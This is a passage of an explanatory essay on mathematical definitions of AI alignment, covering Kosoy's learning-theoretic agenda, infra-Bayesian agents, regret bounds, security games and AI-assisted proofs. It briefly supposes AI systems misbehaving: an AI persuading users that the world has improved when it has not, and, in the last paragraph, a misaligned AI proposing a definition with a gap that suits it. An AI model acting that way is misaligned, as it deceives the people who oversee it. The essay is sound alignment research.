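| logical induction | polynomial-time traders | any finite profit | none | none needed, since the proof is unconditional | none known, though many desirable properties follow |
| matching sampling | the time for 1/ε² runs | ε² times the variance | that short explanations exist | none | none |

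Outcome indistinguishability comes closest to semantic security, and developers can already use it for modest classes of tests. The Center's programme is more ambitious because it aims for guarantees about the networks themselves. Its no-coincidence conjecture is as precise as a hardness assumption, and outsiders can try to refute it. But the conjecture is that an efficient algorithm exists, whereas a hardness assumption rules one out. Proving the conjecture would not necessarily reveal the algorithm, and nobody has shown that a proof would lead to a guarantee about any trained network.

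These standards all concern prediction and reasoning, and none specifies what an aligned action is. An estimator can calculate how often a network will cause a catastrophe only if someone supplies a function that recognises catastrophes. The Center's plan calls for an exact function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The researcher who described the plan in June called this function the plan's most neglected part. One unsolved problem is making the function distinguish an action that improves the world from one that only persuades the user that it has improved.

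## Proposals for a bounded definition of an aligned agent, 2018 to 2026

Any function that recognises catastrophes or improvements depends on somebody's values, so a definition of alignment has to include what the user wants. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the optimal estimators, has worked on such a definition since at least 2018 as part of what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. Its goal is a mathematical theory of agents in which people can prove that a particular AI design is aligned.

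Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI and models its proofs on cryptography. Where theorists cannot prove outright that a design is aligned, she wants them to rest the claim on exact, well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do. People checking the design could then concentrate on those assumptions instead of a long chain of informal steps. She adds that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday, so engineers would still have to verify that the assumptions hold in the real system.

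Kosoy criticizes AIXI for being uncomputable, lacking guarantees for particular environments, relying on observed rewards and being separate from the world. Kosoy also objects that AIXI describes an ideal agent, whereas a theory of alignment also has to describe people, who are not ideal.

### Regret in place of optimality

AIXI is the best agent on average over all computable environments, but an agent acts in only one of them. Kosoy therefore asks for a limit on regret, the reward that someone who knew the environment could have earned minus the reward the agent earns. If regret after T steps is about √T, the average loss per step is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.001 after a million. The agent has then learned its environment in a practical sense, because it earns almost as much per step as if it had known the environment from the start.

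No agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments, because some contain traps. If one of two actions leads to a reward of +1 per step forever and the other to −1, and nothing shows which is which, an agent that chooses wrongly receives 2 less reward per step than it could have.

Excluding traps is not enough. Kosoy describes a terminal that gives a steady reward once the agent types the right password. If the password has 40 bits, a short program can describe the environment, and a wrong guess only wastes time. Yet any agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average. Unlimited computing power does not help, because nothing the agent has seen contains the password. Kosoy suggests that a good definition of regret should treat guessing such a password as luck.

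Limited computing power is a further difficulty. Efficient learning algorithms exist for worlds with few states and no traps, but a world of only 300 switches, each on or off, has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. With traps, approximating the best policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when the agent considers only a few small deterministic worlds.

Kosoy wants a "frugal" universal prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, and is rich enough to describe the real world, but lets an agent find good actions under each hypothesis in polynomial time. She doubts that putting a time limit on ordinary programs will produce one. She would rather replace programs with a language that describes a world as a combination of parts, such as separate places or processes at different speeds. She has several candidate languages but no solution. She also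 thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses such a prior, though no one can write it down. She gives that possibility low priority, partly because many academics are studying it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone could make it safe.

### Worlds that match no hypothesis

A prior an agent can compute with will leave out much of the real world, including other agents as powerful as itself. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a way to analyse learning without assuming that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

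An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this minimum is highest.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two slot machines. The first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an adversary, sets the probabilities anew each round. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.3 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always plays the second.

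If the first machine paid 0.7 in every round and the second 0.4, the agent would earn 0.3 less per round by playing the second than it could have. But infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. That person could also guarantee only 0.4 per round, so the agent's regret is zero. This standard is easier to meet than ordinary regret, so an agent can meet it even in a world it cannot fully describe.

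The agent can still learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, under which the first machine always pays at least 0.6. It can play the first machine and track the average payoff. If the average falls clearly below 0.6, the second hypothesis is false and the agent switches to the second machine. If the average stays at 0.6 or above, the agent is earning as much as either hypothesis guarantees, so it does not matter which is true.

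The worst distribution after an observation may differ from the worst one before it, so an agent that only updated each distribution might abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it. The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by recording, for each distribution, the reward expected in the possibilities that the observation has ruled out.

### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on two machines, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another that does so with probability 0.7. The agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treats that probability as unknown and prepares for the worse case.

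| share of worlds that are risky | agent | catastrophe rate | median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent does as well as a Bayesian who was right about the danger, and far better than one who was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The designer therefore has to decide which dangers to treat as unknown instead of choosing a probability, and that decision can also be wrong.

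They also tried the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, and a second, closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the player to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α dollars on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose accordingly. The agent knew all the rules, so it had nothing to learn, but the case matters for AI systems that deal with people or programs trying to predict them.

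This agent works only with tiny sets of hypotheses and only in situations without lasting consequences. Even then, its regret against the true environment grows in proportion to time.

### From a guarantee to an efficient guarantee

Infra-Bayesian theory is ahead of the experiments. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that for a broad class of slot-machine problems, an agent can keep its infra-Bayesian regret to about √T over T rounds. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended the analysis to problems in which actions change the state of the world. They adapted a very general theory of ordinary regret, and they acknowledge in their announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), that their bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. Kosoy sees close connections between this work and logical induction,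 which would be a modest sign that two approaches to limited reasoning are converging.

Neither of these results limits the agent's computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm, for one special case. In that case, the agent chooses a point x in a ball and sees an outcome y in another ball. Its reward is a fixed linear function of both. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking x to the average outcome, and an adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes that satisfies them.

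Their algorithm refines the two-machine strategy. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, counts outcomes outside the region as less plausible the further out they lie, and plays the action with the best worst case. While the observed outcomes fit the region, the agent earns about what it expected. When their average drifts too far outside, the algorithm enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so these mistakes add little regret. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret over a million rounds is about 1,000, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

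Kosoy and Pathak define an efficient learner with a precision that recalls semantic security. Its running time must be polynomial in T and in the size of the problem, and its regret must be at most

(a polynomial in the size of the problem) × T^(1−α)

for some fixed α above zero. It would not be enough for the average loss to shrink eventually. A learner could then put off an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds had passed that the calculation counted as polynomial in T.

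Small changes to the problem make efficient learning impossible under standard assumptions. If the outcomes fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart instead of a ball, choosing the best action is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. It is also NP-hard if the actions fill a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In another example, choosing is easy for someone who knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step, and the hardness results suggest that a much richer efficient theory will need structure that nobody has yet identified.

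### A description of the world from outside

An AIXI-like agent considers hypotheses about how its actions lead to its observations. Kosoy points out that science works differently, since a physicist looks for simple equations about particles or fields. Equations for the colours that fall on one person's retina would be extremely complicated.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, redefines a hypothesis as a description of the universe and the computations it runs. The agent is one of those computations and has no special position. Its goals concern which computations run and what results they produce, so it can care about things it never observes, and it gains nothing by giving itself false observations.

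The original version had a strange restriction on values, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. An agent could not treat running a computation as bad in itself, so it could not object to, for example, a detailed simulation of someone in pain. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest problem with the framework and outlined a proposed solution.

The outside view may also help with manipulative hypotheses in the universal prior. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. If both reason like AIXI from the same prior, Alice has more reason to suspect that she lives in a simulation built to influence her, so the two may reach very different beliefs from the same evidence. If both are physicalists, Bob must consider that anyone simulating Alice's surroundings in detail would also be simulating him. Kosoy informally conjectures that physicalist agents who start with similar priors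 and share most of their evidence will reach similar beliefs. This could fail if the simulators could fool Alice with a crude copy of Bob.

### A definition of alignment with a user

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does contain a definition of alignment. Let U be the user's utility function, which says how good each possible outcome is for the user, and let Θ be the user's beliefs. An AI that follows policy π is aligned if, approximately,

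π = arg max E_Θ[U],

where the maximum is over the policies that the AI could follow. This has the same form as AIXI's rule, but the user's utility replaces the reward signal and the user's beliefs replace the universal prior. It therefore gives a definite answer to two questions that AIXI leaves open.

Kosoy defends the definition by arguing that a rational user would choose such an AI by their own standards. The AI only starts from the user's beliefs and can reach better ones by seeing more evidence, which answers the objection that the user should prefer an AI with better beliefs. Starting from the same beliefs is also meant to keep the AI from adopting a hypothesis the user would have rejected, such as one that contains a manipulative agent. Critics often object that AIXI assumes designers can install any goal they like, and the shared starting beliefs at least address what may go wrong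 after a goal is installed.

To meet the definition, an AI has to find out what U and Θ are. In Kosoy's proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, the AI would do this in four steps.

1. The AI works out which computations the universe is running and picks out those that are agents.
2. It identifies the user as the agent with which it first exchanges information directly, for example the person who sits with it in a room, reads its screen and appears on its camera.
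3. It infers the user's goals and beliefs from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence it, so that it has no reason to change the user.
4. It pursues those goals better than the user could, with the help of more computing power.

The first step requires a way to tell agents from other things, and an old objection is that any behaviour is perfectly rational for some goal. A rock, for example, achieves the goal of lying still. To address this, Kosoy's measure of agency takes, for each goal, the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as a given policy does, and subtracts the length of a description of the goal (together with a prior). The policy's score is the largest difference that any goal gives. A very short program can lie as still as a rock, so the rock scores about zero. The contrived goal of "doing exactly what this policy does" takes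 as long to describe as the policy, so it does not raise the score.

The measure works badly without a limit on computing. Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well as some grandmaster at a normal speed has a million bits. The grandmaster should score about 999,000. But a program of little more than 1,000 bits can search every possible game, so with unlimited time the score is close to zero. A reader of the status report raised this problem in general form, and Kosoy agreed that the unbounded measure is only a toy model. Her first conjecture about when behaviour determines an agent's goal was precise enough for readers to test, and they refuted it.

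The third and fourth steps are in tension. Kosoy expects the AI to infer goals almost perfectly only from a user who already acts almost perfectly, and the AI could not improve on such a user. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of better planning. She answers the objection that people have no utility functions by arguing that anyone who talks of an AI being good or safe already treats people as having more or less definite values. That is a fair defence of the model as an idealization, but it does not show that an AI could recover those values from a real brain.

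### How much of it exists

| part of the agenda | state in December 2026 | limit on computing |
|---|---|---|
| learning in partly described worlds | proofs for slot-machine problems and some more general ones | polynomial time in one linear case |
| frugal universal prior | several candidate languages | polynomial time is the goal |
| physicalism | definitions and proofs, with a repair proposed | none |
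| measure of agency | a definition and a few simple properties | none |
| Physicalist Superimitation | an informal proposal | none |

Most of what Kosoy and others have proved concerns learning, and the part of the proposal that defines alignment is the least developed. Her 2023 plan was to first turn the proposal into a rigorous toy model, which could be merely computable or even uncomputable. Later versions would limit the model to polynomial memory and then to polynomial time. The assumptions would not have to be realistic enough to guide a real system until after that.

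Since the status report, progress has mostly been on the foundations. In June 2025 Kosoy announced a paper on learners that may give any of several acceptable answers, which is preliminary work towards the frugal prior. Other publications cover time limits in one of the candidate languages, bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents, and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy is also working on agents that learn about mathematics by choosing which programs to run. Running a program seldom does lasting harm, so such an agent could explore safely this way and then use what it learned to act in a world with traps.

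Few people are doing this work. Kosoy's undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists two people in her group, herself and Appel, and spending of about $400,000 over the previous year. She was seeking money to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

### Security games for AI agents

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that Goldwasser first hoped to apply cryptographic tools to alignment, and found it described as agreement with human values. She said she did not know what that meant, "since human values seem to be a moving target". Kosoy's proposal would use one person's values at one time, which would keep them fixed, but it leaves open whose values and which time.

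Other cryptographers and security researchers have formally defined narrower properties. They describe an AI system as two algorithms, one that learns a model from data and one that turns a prompt into a result. A test φ labels each result acceptable or unacceptable. The definitions use two games. In the first, there is no attacker, and the system must produce acceptable results. In the second, an adversary with stated powers, such as seeing the model, choosing prompts or tampering with the training data, tries to cause an unacceptable result. As in cryptography, the system is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage.

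These definitions allow a kind of reduction when φ combines several requirements. Designers can give each requirement to a separate component and derive the security of the whole from the security of the parts. In one design, a "creative" AI writes a program for a task, and a "boring" one runs it only after verifying that it obeys a set of written rules. The creative AI has to write code that is easy to verify. The researchers also proved that keeping training data secret conflicts with giving useful answers.

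They cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly mean keeping secrets, resisting tampering and continuing to work. An agent could have all three and still pursue a goal that nobody wants, unless φ rules that out. The games take φ as given, and the researchers acknowledge that no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful. A chatbot that taught that elephants can fly could satisfy the definition if the company behind it wanted it to teach that. Semantic security does not depend on such a choice, because it protects every fact about a message.

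Work on debate between AI systems also sets explicit limits on computing power. In one recent version, a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller ones and an "estimator" judges how likely each is to be true. The UK's AI Security Institute lists open problems about this method, including whether the estimator needs as much computing power as the current theorem requires. The guarantee concerns answers to questions, so it could become part of a definition of alignment but not the whole definition.

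### What a successor would have to supply

AIXI does not define what an aligned agent should achieve, so limiting its computing power would not be enough to produce a bounded definition of one. In *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, a defender of the model concedes that choosing a utility function that agrees with human values is roughly equivalent to the whole alignment problem, though AIXI does separate that choice from the rest. A bounded definition therefore needs a property to guarantee, as well as counterparts to the computational bound, hardness assumption and reduction behind semantic security.

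1. A property to guarantee. Kosoy's formula is the clearest candidate, but it depends on a definition of the user's goals and beliefs that does not yet work for real people.
2. A resource bound on both the agent and the people or programs that check it. If the agent has more computing power than its checkers, the guarantee must cover failures that they could not detect for themselves.
3. An assumption in the place of factoring. It has to be exact enough for an outsider to refute. The no-coincidence conjecture is, but Kosoy's conjecture about agreement between physicalist agents is not yet. Alignment probably also needs an assumption of the opposite kind from cryptography's, that something is easy, because the AI has to be able to learn the user's goals from the evidence available.
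4. A reduction. Given any efficient AI that passed the required checks and still acted against its user noticeably often, the proof would have to turn that AI into a refutation of the assumption.

Nobody has all four components for alignment. Kosoy and Pathak have a property, a bound and a proof, but the property is good performance on a kind of bandit problem. The security games lack only a φ that means "aligned".

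Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked on alignment for several years, writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that progress in the field has been almost entirely empirical. The fear is that methods with only empirical support will stop working when AI becomes much more capable. Aaronson still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do about this.

### Whether AI could supply it

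AI has already contributed to Kosoy's agenda. She and Pathak, working mostly by themselves, proved the hardness results and developed a slower learner, with regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found a way to reduce the regret to 1,000. As with the famous machine proofs of 2026, people had already stated the problem and what would count as a better answer, so finding the improvement did not require deciding whether guaranteed reward was the right thing to measure.

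Two reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagree about the value of safety research in the setting of AIXI. One thinks it is overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans that rely on automating research. The other thinks it is underrated, asks who is thinking hard about what large numbers of automated researchers are supposed to do, and suggests that they might solve the problems Kosoy has stated. The second view seems stronger while AI systems are better at answering exact questions than at choosing them. If they become good at both, there will be less reason to work out the questions in advance.

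Much of testing a definition is ordinary mathematics, which AI does well. Leike and Hutter discredited Pareto optimality by proving that every policy has it, and Sloan supported semantic security by proving it equivalent to two other definitions. An OpenAI model found the counterexample that damaged the Alignment Research Center's account of "mechanistic". An AI system could look for such results within hours of someone proposing a definition, so researchers could propose many more definitions and discard most of them.

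An AI could also propose definitions. A proof checker would confirm what follows from them, but people would still have to judge whether the definitions describe what people want. A misaligned AI might offer a definition with a gap that suited it. Such gaps are easy to miss even when they are accidental. Everyone had overlooked the one Sloan found in the definitions of secrecy.
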